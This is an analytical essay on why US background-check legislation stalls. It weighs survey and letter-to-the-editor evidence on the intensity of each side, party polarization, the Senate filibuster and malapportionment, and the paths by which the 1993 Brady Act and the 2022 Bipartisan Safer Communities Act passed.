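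Supporters of gun control are hard to mobilize partly because any gain in safety is small for each person and shared by everyone, including people who did nothing to get the law passed. Someone who doesn't expect to be shot won't feel that he loses much by doing nothing. Gun owners can see what they stand to lose, and people tend to react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain.

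Goss did not think this was enough to prevent a movement. The campaigns against alcohol and smoking also asked people to work for benefits that everyone would share, and both became mass movements. In her view, they succeeded by finding sponsors to pay some of the costs, making the benefits feel personal, and convincing volunteers that their efforts would achieve something.

Gun-control groups struggled to find sponsors. Tax law discouraged foundations from paying for political advocacy. Women's organizations had supplied money and volunteers to earlier reform campaigns, but by the 1970s they had turned to feminist causes. Gun-rights lobbyists had also persuaded legislators to pass laws that kept sympathetic government agencies from helping.

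Gun-control groups caused some of the problems themselves. Their leaders presented gun control as a way to fight crime, which made it sound like a matter for police and policy experts rather than parents. They also pursued ambitious national laws, while the NRA and its affiliates worked through one state legislature after another, so volunteers for gun control in most places had no local campaign they could win. Goss counted 3,247 *New York Times* stories about gun control between 1958 and 2000, and only 13 percent mentioned any sign of an active public.

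The most persuasive part of her case is that more people took part when groups changed their approach. In the late 1990s, campaigners began talking about children's safety, and in May 2000 they held the first major national demonstration for gun control. Participation also grew in three campaigns that pursued smaller, step-by-step goals. Evidently some supporters had been willing to act but had lacked an opportunity. It is hard to say how many more there were, because people who tell a pollster they would join a movement may not do so.

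### What changed in letters to newspapers

In *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?* (2023), Goss and Lacombe examined whether gun-rights supporters were still the more active side. They collected every letter to the editor about gun laws that they could find in four newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Chicago Tribune*, *Arizona Republic* and *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, and recorded which side each writer took. Most of their analysis covers the 4,441 letters printed between 1980 and 2019.

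Until the mid-2000s, pro-gun letters outnumbered letters for regulation by two or three to one. The share of letters for regulation then rose from about a third to about half between 2009 and 2010, and pro-gun letters have trailed since. The subject also stopped fading away between mass shootings. The papers printed an average of 19 letters a year about gun laws in the three quietest years of the 1980s, and 104 a year in the three quietest years of the 2010s.

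Goss and Lacombe think gun-control supporters had begun to feel threatened, as gun owners had for decades. From the mid-2000s onward, more of them wrote about mass shootings. Others reacted to looser gun laws, especially in Arizona and Georgia, which had both just allowed guns in bars. One writer felt nervous walking into a synagogue. This fear is the personal stake that Goss had found missing in 2006, although she and Lacombe call their evidence for it somewhat inconclusive.

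They had expected mothers to be behind the change, since groups such as Moms Demand Action had recruited them. Women wrote more letters supporting regulation, but the number from men rose even more. The rise also began before gun-control groups had much money, which is evidence against the theory that supporters were waiting for better organizations. At least in this case, many people became active first and the large organizations followed.

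Letters to the editor are an unusual measure of political activity and may be unreliable. Editors choose which letters to print and may have come to prefer those favoring regulation. Gun-rights supporters may also have left newspapers for websites and talk radio.

Goss and Lacombe answer that all four newspapers showed the same shift, and that earlier research had found editors trying to print a representative sample of letters. They also cite a 2012 survey in which 40 percent of daily newspaper readers were conservative and 22 percent liberal. These replies are reasonable, but editors in four cities could have changed their selections in the same direction, and people who still read a newspaper may have stopped writing to it. The four newspapers are also a poor guide to Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, the home states of the four Democrats who opposed Manchin-Toomey on substance.

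### What changed in contacts with officials

Surveys don't depend on what editors choose to print. Goss and Lacombe compared three that asked people whether they had contacted an elected official about guns, and classed respondents as gun-rights or gun-control supporters by their views on carrying concealed weapons. Gun-control supporters made up 41 percent of those who had contacted an official in the 1996 survey, about half in 2017, and 60 percent in 2018.

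The table shows these results alongside the other surveys of political action and voting. Each row uses its own definition of the two sides, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

| Year | What people said | Gun-rights side | Gun-control side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Contacted an official in the past five years | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 2011 | Had both written to an official and given money | 13% | 3% |
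| 2013 | Had taken at least one of four political actions | 45% | 26% |
| 2013 | Would reject a candidate who disagreed on guns | 41% | 31% |
| 2017 | Had ever contacted an official | 22% | 15% |
| 2017 | Contacted an official in the past year | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 2018 | Contacted an official in the past year | 6.3% | 7.9% |

The two rows on contacting officials in 2017 seem to conflict, though both use Pew data from that year. The first counts people who had ever contacted an official, so it includes letters from decades when gun-rights supporters were clearly more active. It also compares people who wanted looser laws with those who wanted stricter ones, and omits those who thought the laws were about right. Many in that middle group would presumably oppose a new gun law, and only 10 percent of the group had ever contacted an official, so leaving them out makes opponents of new laws look more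 active than they were.

The reversal in 2018 is less certain than the narrowing that came before it. The lead was only 1.6 points, and it came in the year of the Parkland shooting, when interest in gun control was unusually high. The 1996 survey asked about activity over five years rather than one, so it can't show whether either side became more active in absolute terms, but it still shows which side was ahead at the time.

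### Had the gap closed before the 2013 vote?

The letters cast doubt on Obama's explanation of the Senate vote. If they are a good measure of intensity, gun-control supporters had caught up by about 2010, three years before Manchin-Toomey failed, so a gap in intensity could not explain the amendment's defeat.

Other evidence suggests that the gap closed later. In the 2011 survey, a year or so after the letters changed, opponents of gun permits were still four times as likely as supporters to have both written to an official and given money. Schuman and Presser report in Contexts that Pew repeated the questions at their suggestion in January 2013 and got the same results. Gun-rights supporters were still ahead in Pew's May survey, a month after the vote.

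Senators could also gauge each side's commitment more directly from their own mail than from newspaper letters pages, and a senator from North Dakota had little reason to care about the debate in the *Chicago Tribune*. Lacombe writes in Good Authority that letters and phone calls to Congress from NRA members far outnumbered those from gun-control supporters in 2013, as they had in the 1930s and 1960s.

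The gap therefore probably narrowed first among people who write to newspapers, and it was still wide in April 2013 among people who contact politicians, give money and vote based on gun policy. The letters study doesn't rule out Obama's account of that month's vote, but his account is harder to apply to later failures. By 2018 the two sides were contacting officials at similar rates, yet the Senate never voted on the universal background-check bills that the House passed in 2019 and 2021.

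The national figures might hide a gap in intensity that persists in rural states, whose senators have often decided the outcome. Politicians might also be slow to notice that gun-control supporters have become more active, particularly if they remember colleagues who lost their seats. But if the gap has closed, something other than intensity must now explain much of why background checks fail in Congress.

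### The newest polls and a weaker NRA

Recent polls show that guns matter to many voters, but not which side cares more. In May 2026, 43 percent of registered voters told Napolitan News Service (2026) that gun laws were very important to how they would vote for Congress. A month earlier, 45 percent said so, while 78 percent said the same about the economy and 70 percent about health care. Gun laws ranked above abortion and climate change, at 39 percent each.

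Someone who wants universal background checks and someone who fears them could both give that answer, and we can't infer from it whether either would reject a candidate over the issue. Pew's 2013 question is better for finding single-issue voters, but Pew asked it before gun-control supporters became as likely as gun-rights supporters to contact officials.

The NRA is in much worse shape than it was in 2013. In 2016 it spent about $413 million but took in only $367 million, according to Ballotpedia. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve it in 2020, and it declared bankruptcy in early 2021, which Lacombe thought might be a ploy to sidestep the lawsuit. The courts rejected the bankruptcy and did not dissolve the NRA. But LaPierre resigned in January 2024, after leading the group for more than three decades, and a jury found the next month that he had misspent its money. Caffrey (2024)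 describes the NRA as having fewer members and continuing financial trouble, but still influencing the debate over gun rights.

Many of the people who bought their first gun in 2020 were women, people of color or Democrats. Lacombe saw this as another problem for the NRA in 2021, because a group so close to Trump would have trouble recruiting them. He thought these new owners might be more open to moderate regulation than existing NRA members, and that they could change what it means politically to own a gun.

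Congress has not extended background checks to most private sales since then, and a weaker NRA might make little difference. Four in five gun owners were not members even before its worst troubles, so most never depended on it for their identity as gun owners. Those who did get that identity from the NRA can keep it after they stop paying dues. And because many of them now see owning a gun as part of being a Republican, they can take their political cues from the party instead.

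## How much of the stalemate comes from party polarization and Senate rules?

In November 1993, 16 of the 44 Republican senators voted for the Brady Act, which led to the background check system. In 2013, four of the 45 Republicans voted to extend the checks to gun shows and advertised sales. In both years each state had two senators, most bills needed sixty votes to get past a filibuster, and Democrats held about 55 seats. The biggest difference was that the parties had become more divided over guns.

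### How guns became a party issue

The Senate passed the Gun Control Act of 1968 by 70 to 17, with members of both parties on each side. The coalitions were still mixed in the early 1990s. The table counts the legislators who crossed party lines on four background-check votes, excluding Harry Reid's procedural switch in 2013.

| Vote | Republicans in favor | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|
| Brady Act, House, 1993 | 54 of 173 (31%) | 69 of 253 (27%) |
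| Brady Act, Senate, 1993 | 16 of 44 (36%) | 8 of 55 (15%) |
| Manchin-Toomey, Senate, 2013 | 4 of 45 (9%) | 4 of 52 (8%) |
| Checks on nearly all sales, House, 2021 | 8 of 210 (4%) | 1 of 220 (under 1%) |

The 2021 bill was the most ambitious of these, so its low Republican support is unsurprising. But Manchin-Toomey would have modestly extended a system that had been running for 15 years, and it still won a much smaller share of Republicans than the law that started the system.

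Many Democrats learned to fear the issue in 1994. In May, the House passed a ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" by 216 to 214, and President Bill Clinton signed a version of it in September. In November, Democrats lost 54 House seats and control of both chambers. Two months later, Clinton told a Cleveland newspaper that 20 members had lost their seats because of the fight over the ban. If he was right, Democrats would have kept the House without that fight, because Republicans had won only 12 seats more than they needed for a majority.

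Clinton may have been wrong to blame the assault weapons ban for Democrats' losses in 1994. Democrats had also raised taxes and failed to pass his health care plan, and many of the seats they lost were in Southern districts that had been moving toward Republicans for years. A study of NRA endorsements by Kenny and colleagues found that they helped Republican challengers that year, but a gain of about two percentage points would decide only the closest races. But gun owners didn't need an endorsement to be angry about the ban, so the study could have missed part of their influence. Whether or not Clinton was right, a rural-state Democrat who believed him had good reason to avoid gun bills.

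By then the NRA had been moving toward the Republicans since the late 1970s. It still endorsed some Democrats, but 99.6 percent of the about $7.5 million it spent on its own campaigning in the 2012 elections went toward helping Republicans or defeating Democrats, according to The Century Foundation's *How the Senate Killed Gun Control in One Map*. A Democrat who voted with the NRA could hope to avoid its opposition but could not expect much help from it.

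### The widening gap among voters

Pew Research Center's *Gun Policy Remains Divisive, But Several Proposals Still Draw Bipartisan Support* (2018) reports that in 2010, 65 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats thought protecting gun rights was more important than controlling gun ownership. By 2018, the figures were 76 and 19 percent. The gap between the parties grew from 32 to 57 points, and Democrats moved slightly more than Republicans.

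The partisan divide over guns was still wide in 2024. In Pew Research Center's *Gun attitudes and the 2024 election* (2024), 83 percent of Joe Biden's supporters said the growing number of guns in the country was bad for society, compared with 21 percent of Donald Trump's. In a separate survey that spring, 68 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans called gun violence a very big national problem.

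Background checks divide voters much less. In the 2018 survey, 91 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored checks on private and gun-show sales, a gap of 12 points. So Republican and Democratic voters disagree sharply about guns in general but mostly agree on this policy. Politicians from the two parties vote as if their voters disagreed about background checks too.

The parties also differ in gun ownership. Mark Joslyn, a political scientist at the University of Kansas, told Grossmann that the share of Republicans who own a gun has stayed about constant since the 1970s, while the share among Democrats and independents has fallen a lot. Gun owners were always more likely than other people to vote Republican, and the gap grew between the 1970s and 2012. Joslyn attributed much of the gap to people without guns moving away from the Republicans.

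He acknowledged that this trend looks a lot like the general polarization of American politics, so guns may not have caused most of it. But it still weakens the gun-rights minority's leverage over Democratic senators, who have fewer of its votes to lose as more gun owners become reliable Republican voters.

### Party mattered more than state

The next table uses ProPublica's list of the Manchin-Toomey votes to compare party with other influences. It divides the senators by party and by who won their state in the 2012 presidential election. It leaves out Reid and counts the two independents as Democrats.

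| Senators voting yes | States Obama won | States Mitt Romney won |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 42 of 42 | 8 of 12 |
| Republicans | 3 of 9 | 1 of 36 |

Senators from states that favored the other party were more likely to vote against their own party, so their voters probably influenced them. But in the states Romney won, two-thirds of Democratic senators voted yes, compared with only one of 36 Republicans.

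Comparing two senators from the same state is even better, because their constituents have the same number of gun owners and the same opinions about background checks. In 2013, 17 states had one senator from each party. In 11 of those states, counting Reid as a supporter, the Democrat supported the amendment and the Republican opposed it. Both senators opposed it in Alaska, Arkansas and North Dakota, and both supported it in Illinois, Maine and Pennsylvania.

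How strongly each state's voters feel cannot explain those 11 pairs on its own, but it can if we add that the two senators depend on different voters. A Republican in Ohio needs the gun owners who vote in Republican primaries, and his Democratic colleague doesn't.

Economists who favor the intense-minority explanation cite how well their statistical model fits the vote. LSE's *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation is the victory* (2013) reports that the model, based on gun votes from 1993 to 2010, correctly predicts the positions of 93 of 99 senators, again leaving out Reid. But simply guessing that every Democrat would vote yes and every Republican no would have got 91 right. The model may still be correct about why senators vote as they do, but its success in 2013 is hardly evidence for it.

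### Fifty-nine votes

The amendment got 54 votes, or 55 counting Reid. If Mark Pryor, Mark Begich, Max Baucus and Heidi Heitkamp had also voted yes, it would have had 59, one short of the 60 it needed.

The amendment would have failed even if every Democrat had ignored the gun lobby, because only four Republicans supported it and the sponsors needed a fifth. With four Democrats defecting, they needed nine. Democrats' fear of gun owners was not enough to sink a bill by itself. In 1993 the Brady Act lost eight Democrats and still passed the Senate with 63 votes, because 16 Republicans supported it. Even that vote was close, since a filibuster had held the bill at 57 votes the day before.

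The four Democrats may not all have been afraid, either. Roll Call's *How 37 Percent of the Nation Still Rules in 100-Member Senate* (2013) assumed that the three whose seats were up in 2014 thought they could lose if they voted with their party. But Baucus announced six days after the vote that he would not run again. He may have been undecided about running when he voted, or he may have disagreed with the bill.

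Pryor and Begich both ran and lost. So did Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina, Democrats in similar states who had voted for the amendment. We can't tell from these four results how much the gun vote helped or hurt any of them, but voting against background checks was not enough to save Pryor or Begich in states that were turning Republican.

The count of 59 comes from arithmetic, and an actual vote might have gone differently because senators know roughly how a vote will turn out before they cast it. With 59 senators in favor, any one of the remaining 41 could have saved the bill. The White House and the Newtown families would have concentrated on the most persuadable, and one of those senators might have given in. But some senators who voted yes expecting the bill to fail might have hesitated if it had been about to pass.

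### Why Republicans opposed a bill their voters seemed to like

Republican voters liked the idea of background checks much more than they liked the bill. A week after the vote, fewer than half of Republicans told Gallup that the Senate should have passed it. A Republican senator who voted no was therefore not defying four-fifths of his party's voters, even if that many favored checks in principle.

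He may also have been following his state's opinion of gun control in general. Gallup's *Senate Defeats Background Check Measure, Which 91% of Public Supports. Why?* describes an analysis by the political scientist Brian Schaffner, who found that support for stricter gun laws in each state was closely related to its senators' votes that day on banning assault weapons. Frank Newport suggests in the article that senators might have seen background checks as a symbol of gun control or a first step toward more of it. This would explain votes in Wyoming better than votes in Ohio, where the two senators represented the same public but voted differently.

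Newport also suggested that primary elections play a part. A senator has to win his party's nomination before he faces the whole state, and few people vote in primaries. Suppose 6 percent of a state's voters would reject any senator who supported a gun bill, and half of them vote in the Republican primary. If only 15 percent of the state's voters take part in that primary, this group makes up a fifth of primary voters. That might be enough to deny him the nomination, even if the group is too small to defeat him in November.

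This is plausible, and it would mean that an intense minority was influencing Republicans as well as Democrats. But it is conjecture about the 2013 vote, because Newport had no evidence that any particular senator was worried about a primary. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia and Mike Johanns of Nebraska clearly weren't, since both had announced that winter that they were retiring, and both voted no. Their votes show that a Republican could oppose the bill without facing a primary. But two senators are too few to settle the matter, and a retiring senator may still care what his friends and supporters at home think.

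Party loyalty could have had the same effect. Senators rely on their party for committee posts, campaign money and support for their own bills, and they spend their days with colleagues who agree with them. The 11 states where the senators split along party lines are good evidence that party made a difference, but they do not show whether the reason was loyalty, conviction or fear of a primary challenge. Many Republicans had joined the party partly because they opposed gun control, and their speeches about a gun registry may have been sincere.

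Some Republicans may also have wanted to deny Obama a victory. He had won re-election five months earlier and had made background checks a priority, so a new law would have been his achievement. The best evidence comes from Pat Toomey, the amendment's Republican sponsor. About two weeks after the vote, he told Pennsylvania newspaper editors that some people on his side had not wanted to be seen helping the president. He then qualified the remark, saying he had meant Republicans around the country and not only senators. Toomey had spent weeks asking his colleagues for their votes, so his impression carries some weight. But he did not say how many senators voted no for this reason, and nobody else has measured it.

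If this last motive was important, a president who campaigns for a popular bill can make it harder to pass, because his support signals to the other party's voters that they should oppose it. Nevada's Republican leaders tried to send voters the same signal in 2016, and the vote there was far closer than the polls.

### What the sixty-vote threshold did

By 2013, the two parties' leaders had an understanding that the minority could insist on sixty votes for any controversial amendment, as Roll Call explains, so that filibusters would not take up the whole calendar. Senate rules did not themselves require sixty votes for an amendment. Reid asked all senators to agree to a sixty-vote threshold for each gun amendment, and nobody objected.

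He did not ask for a simple majority because, according to a news article quoted by a reader in *Undemocracy and the US Senate, Background Checks Edition* (Durning, 2013), a lower threshold would probably have let gun-rights supporters add their own amendments to the bill. The day's results support this. Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013) lists seven votes on amendments, and none reached sixty, but five won a majority. Those five included the background checks amendment, the concealed-carry proposal and one on veterans' gun rights, which got 56 votes.

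Without the threshold, the Senate bill would probably have extended background checks and also let people carry concealed guns across state lines. Many gun-control supporters would have hated it. In 2004, the NRA turned against a bill it badly wanted because the Senate had added background checks, and Democrats could likewise have turned against this one because of concealed carry. Any bill that passed the Senate would then have gone to the House, where Republicans had a majority and their leaders decided which bills got a vote.

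The sixty-vote threshold matters most when Democrats control the House, the Senate and the presidency but have fewer than sixty Senate seats. This was the case in 2021, when the House passed its bill for the second time. Democrats had half the Senate seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so if a simple majority had been enough, they could have passed the bill if they all agreed.

### What equal representation of states did

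The Senate's tilt toward small states has grown. When the first Congress met, Virginia had about 12 or 13 times as many people as Delaware. By 2013, California had 66 times as many as Wyoming.

To see how this affected Manchin-Toomey, we can assign half of each state's population to each of its senators. By the Census Bureau's 2013 figures, in D.C. Office of Planning's *Annual Estimates of the Population for the United States, Regions, States*, the 54 senators who voted yes represented about 196 million people, or 62 percent of the population of the fifty states. Adding Reid raises the share to 63 percent and leaves the 45 real opponents with 37 percent. Roll Call and Durning reached the same split the day after the vote.

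The amendment would have cleared even a 60 percent threshold if senators' votes had counted in proportion to their states' populations. It would also have passed with two equal votes per state if there had been no filibuster, so blocking it took both rules.

But 62 percent is only slightly more than 60, and the method counts all 38 million Californians as supporters because both their senators voted yes. It also assumes that the same people would have been elected and voted the same way under different Senate rules. The figure measures how the Senate weights its members' votes, not how many Americans wanted the bill.

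Small states were less united against background checks than some accounts suggest. Dáte (2013), in *Historically Speaking, No Surprise In Senate Gun Control Vote*, counted 35 of the 45 real no votes (78 percent) from states that benefit from over-representation. But 33 of the 50 states have smaller populations than average, so they hold 66 percent of Senate seats and would have cast about 30 of the 45 no votes if state size had made no difference.

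The Century Foundation gives a fairer summary, using figures from the journalist Ezra Klein. Senators from the 25 largest states voted 33 to 17 for the amendment, and those from the 25 smallest voted 29 to 21 against it. The difference is real, but both senators from Texas and both from Georgia voted against the amendment, while both senators from Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island and Hawaii voted for it.

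The Senate's equal representation of states has affected many votes besides this one. *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment* (2022) recalculated 804 important Senate votes from 1961 to 2019, giving larger states more weight while still somewhat favoring small ones, and found that equal representation consistently tilts results toward what Republicans want. Johnson writes in *The design of the US Senate is weighted towards representing the views* that a Senate based on population would have reversed many key votes, including some on gun control.

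Explanations based on the Senate's design can overlook how strongly voters feel. A National Review article quoted by the gun-rights group Firearms Policy Coalition criticizes three liberal writers for this, and argues that more people will vote against a politician for supporting gun control than will vote for him. The Brady Act passed under the same Senate rules, which also suggests that the rules aren't the whole explanation. They let a minority of senators block a bill, and by 2013 nearly all of that minority was Republican.

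### How polarization helped gun-control supporters

Polarization made background checks harder to pass, but it probably also made their supporters more active. Goss and Lacombe argue that polarization led more people to react to mass shootings and looser gun laws. Once people connect gun control with the Democratic Party, a school shooting can anger Democrats who never had a particular interest in guns, because they blame Republicans for it.

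Their evidence is what gun-control supporters wrote to newspapers. Hostility toward the NRA and gun-rights supporters was high throughout the 40 years they studied but didn't rise, while hostility toward Republicans rose as more people began writing in favor of regulation. The two researchers say they are inferring the most plausible story from several kinds of evidence about a single issue. The timing would look similar if people who were already becoming more hostile to Republicans had started to mention guns as one more complaint.

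Pew's 2018 survey gives their argument some independent support. Among Republicans, gun owners were more likely than non-owners to have posted about guns online, given money or contacted an official in the past year. Among Democrats, owning a gun made little difference. We would expect this if Republicans become active on guns mainly because they own them, and Democrats mainly because of their party. Overall the two parties were about equally active, except that 5 percent of Democrats had been to a rally or protest, compared with 1 percent of Republicans.

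According to Goss and Lacombe, the combined budgets of the main national gun-control groups also grew, from about $12 million in 2010 to $162 million in 2019. The Sandy Hook massacre and large donors explain part of that growth, but groups that can recruit from a whole political party have many more potential members than groups that rely on people with a personal connection to gun violence. Goss and Lacombe also cite research finding that Republican candidates have begun to lose support in places that have had a school shooting.

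For an intense minority, then, joining a party has advantages and disadvantages. In 1993, gun owners had 69 Democrats on their side in the House, and they could threaten or reward politicians in either party. By 2021 they had only one House Democrat, but they had nearly every Republican, which is enough to block a bill in the Senate. That makes their position in Congress more secure, because it no longer depends on gun owners caring more than their opponents do.

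The effects of party polarization are clearest in the states, where one party often governs alone and most legislatures have no sixty-vote threshold like the Senate's. Jay Barth told Grossmann that after Obama's elections, some states loosened their gun laws and others tightened them, largely depending on their legislatures' ideology. Gun owners in Republican states got more than they could have won from a divided legislature, while those in Democratic states faced a majority party that had little to fear from them because few of its voters owned guns.

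## When have gun laws passed despite the opposition?

Congress passed the Brady Act in 1993 and the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in 2022 over the NRA's opposition. Both laws won Republican votes, and neither required background checks for sales between ordinary gun owners. Several states have passed stricter laws than Congress has, while others have loosened theirs.

### The Brady Act's seven years in Congress

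In 1981 a man trying to kill President Ronald Reagan shot Reagan's press secretary, James Brady, and left him permanently disabled. Brady's wife, Sarah, became a leader of the lobbying group Handgun Control. In February 1987 two Ohio Democrats introduced the first Brady bill, which would have made handgun buyers wait seven days.

The Brady bill's sponsors narrowed it early. In June 1988, a House committee approved a version that no longer covered private sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (1994). The House still voted 228 to 182 that September to replace the bill with a plan to study how dealers could identify felons.

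The NRA proposed an instant computerized check of criminal records as an alternative to a waiting period. George Mitchell, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had opposed the original bill, but in 1991 he combined the two ideas. His compromise required buyers to wait five days until the instant system was ready, when the waiting period would end. The Senate approved it by 67 to 32, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5-Day Wait on Handgun Sales OKd by Senate*, but it was part of a larger crime bill that later died in a filibuster.

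The NRA nearly endorsed the compromise. The Christian Science Monitor's *NRA Came Close to Backing Brady Bill* reports that an NRA lobbyist said the group would have done so if the bill had also overridden stricter state laws, such as California's 15-day wait. He thought Mitchell had agreed to this, but Mitchell's spokeswoman said he never had.

In 1993 the Brady bill was stuck in a House committee until President Clinton called the chairman on November 1 and asked him to release it, according to the Clinton Library's *The Legislative Process*. The House passed it nine days later. In the Senate, supporters twice fell three votes short of ending a filibuster. The bill passed 63 to 36 the next day, after they agreed to end the waiting-period phase sooner. At least seven Republicans who had voted to continue the filibuster voted for the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Called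 Back After GOP Blocks Brady Gun Bill*. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, then held up the final text for a few days until Democrats agreed to consider his remaining changes separately.

During that last delay, Mitchell said that a proposal that 90 percent of the public supported was bound to become law in a democracy. Obama cited the same percentage 20 years later, after his side lost. The Brady Act's popularity may have helped it pass, but its supporters also spent nearly seven years on it, gave up checks on private sales and adopted much of the NRA's alternative.

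### From Buffalo and Uvalde to a new law

On May 14, 2022, a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later, another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Both men were 18 and had passed background checks at licensed dealers, so universal checks would not have stopped them.

On the day of the Uvalde shooting, Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat, asked Republican leaders which of their senators might negotiate. They sent her to John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who had represented Newtown in the House at the time of the Sandy Hook shooting, joined them for the Democrats. By June 12, ten senators from each party had agreed on an outline. Cornyn walked out of the talks for a time over red-flag laws and gun restrictions for abusive boyfriends, but the negotiators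 released the bill's text on June 21.

On June 23, 2022, the Senate voted 65 to 34 to end a filibuster of a gun violence bill and passed it that night by 65 to 33, according to the Associated Press' *Senate passes gun violence bill with bipartisan support, ending decades of inaction* (2022). All 50 Democrats and 15 Republicans voted for it. The House passed it the next day, 234 to 193, with 14 Republicans in favor, and President Biden signed it on June 25.

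The negotiators aimed much of the law at buyers like the two gunmen. When someone under 21 tries to buy a gun, the check now includes juvenile records, and officials can take up to ten days, instead of three, to look into them. This part of the law expires in 2032. In the first months after Biden signed the law, the longer checks stopped 119 sales to young buyers.

The law also extended the gun ban for domestic abusers to people convicted of abusing someone they were dating. The ban had previously covered only people who had married, lived with or had a child with the victim. The law made gun trafficking and straw purchasing specific federal crimes, nine years after a similar proposal failed in the Senate. Its new definition of a gun dealer required more people who sell guns for profit to get a license and run background checks on their buyers.

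States got $750 million for crisis programs, which could include red-flag laws. A state that didn't want such a law could spend its share on mental health courts or drug courts instead. Much of the rest of the $13 billion package went to mental health services and schools.

The law left out universal checks and even the checks at gun shows that Manchin and Toomey had proposed. It did not ban assault weapons or large magazines, and it left the minimum age for buying a rifle from a dealer at 18. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said his party cooperated because Democrats were willing to drop such measures.

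The Supreme Court gave gun-rights supporters another reason to feel secure on the day of the Senate vote, when it struck down New York's strict limits on carrying handguns in public. McConnell called the decision and the bill "complementary victories," the Associated Press reports. The ruling can't explain the deal, which negotiators had already reached, but it may have made the vote easier to defend.

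### Which Republicans voted yes

Fifteen Republican senators supported the 2022 law, compared with four for Manchin-Toomey. Nine of the 15 had been in the Senate in 2013. Toomey and Collins had voted for background checks then, and the other seven, including McConnell, Cornyn and Lindsey Graham, had voted against them. Those seven senators' votes are good evidence that the bill's content mattered, because they had opposed a broader measure after a similar massacre, also under a Democratic president.

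Their circumstances had changed too, as three of the seven were about to retire. The 15 supporters as a whole had unusually little to fear from voters. *Who are the 15 Republican senators who voted in favor of the gun safety bill?* lists Toomey, Rob Portman, Roy Blunt and Richard Burr as retiring. Only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana were running that year. The table compares the 15 with the rest of the Senate's 50 Republicans.

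| Republican senators in June 2022 | Voted for the law |
|---|---|
| Leaving the Senate by January 2023 | 4 of 6 |
| Next election in 2024 or 2026 | 9 of 29 |
| Running for re-election in 2022 | 2 of 15 |

Murkowski and Young were also safer than they look, because neither still had to win a Republican-only primary. Young had already won his in May, and Murkowski's state, Alaska, had just replaced its party primaries with a single primary open to all voters.

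Republicans seem to have been less likely to vote yes when they were close to an election, a pattern Bouton and colleagues did not clearly find in their study of earlier gun votes. But the numbers are small. If the 15 yes votes had been spread at random, there would still have been about a one in twelve chance that two or fewer came from senators running that year. Retirement didn't guarantee a yes vote, since two departing senators opposed the law in 2022 and two retiring Republicans had opposed Manchin-Toomey in 2013.

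The four Republicans who supported Manchin-Toomey took more risk. None was retiring. Collins faced reelection the next year, although Obama had won Maine, and the other three were not up for reelection until 2016.

Republican leaders split over the 2022 bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Coalition behind gun bill reveals a sharp Senate Republican split* (2022) notes that McConnell's two most senior deputies, John Thune and John Barrasso, opposed it in the first test vote, as did several senators with presidential ambitions. During the negotiations, delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed Cornyn and passed a resolution condemning his role. He next faced voters in 2026, and lost the Republican primary to Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. It is impossible to say how much the gun law contributed to his loss, because four years and many other disputes came in between. But a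 Republican senator considering a similar deal will probably remember what happened to Cornyn.

Democrats were united in 2022 partly because they had lost the seats where supporting a gun bill carried the most political risk. By then, Republicans held the seats of all four Democrats who had opposed Manchin-Toomey on substance, and none of those Republicans voted for the new law.

### Everytown and Moms Demand Action

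Gun-control supporters were better organized in 2022 than they had been in 2013. Shannon Watts founded Moms Demand Action in Indianapolis the day after the Sandy Hook shooting and modeled it on Mothers Against Drunk Driving. A year later, Moms Demand Action merged with Mayors Against Illegal Guns, which Michael Bloomberg of New York and Thomas Menino of Boston had started in 2006. The combined group became Everytown for Gun Safety.

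The mayors' group had already spent about $12 million on ads about senators' positions on Manchin-Toomey, as much as the main national gun-control groups' combined budgets for 2010. Bloomberg, a billionaire, planned to put $50 million into the cause in 2014 and wanted Everytown to match the NRA's influence. That year Everytown endorsed more than 100 candidates in 28 states and spent over $3.2 million on Washington State's background-check measure. It announced a $60 million budget for the 2020 elections.

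Everytown claimed four million members by October 2017, close to the number the NRA usually claims, but people can join Everytown without paying dues. After the Parkland shooting, it started a student branch, which had formed more than 900 local groups by 2025. Everytown's political arm took in $57.1 million in 2024, not counting its separate charity.

Much of that money comes from Bloomberg, so it is weak evidence of how much ordinary supporters care. In Hill's model, politicians learn how strongly people feel from sacrifices that lukewarm people wouldn't make, and a billionaire's donation shows only how the billionaire feels. The volunteers are better evidence, but Jay Barth told Grossmann that few places outside the most urban parts of the country have enough gun-control activists to lobby in person. Indiana, where Moms Demand Action began, dropped its permit requirement for carrying a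 handgun in 2022 despite the group's opposition.

Goss and Lacombe believe sustained public engagement was pivotal to the 2022 law. Their data show that gun-control supporters had become more active, but the letters in the data stop in 2019, so they can't show what changed any senator's mind.

### States moving in opposite directions

At least 22 states require background checks on some private gun sales. Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware and New York expanded their checks within months of Sandy Hook. Virginia expanded its checks in 2020, after Democrats won control of the legislature in an election where Everytown outspent the NRA. Michigan and Minnesota followed in 2023, also after Democrats took full control of state government.

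Republican states have instead loosened their gun laws. Goss and Lacombe count 23 states that had stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed gun by early 2022, and 30 with "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force outside the home if they feel threatened. By the end of 2024, 29 states allowed people to carry without a permit.

State gun laws continued to diverge in 2025. Washington passed a law requiring a permit to buy a gun from May 2027. Colorado passed a training requirement for buyers of many semi-automatic guns, effective in August 2026, and Rhode Island voted to end sales of many semi-automatic rifles from July 2026. Texas prohibited its courts and local governments from adopting red-flag orders, and Maine's voters approved such orders two months later.

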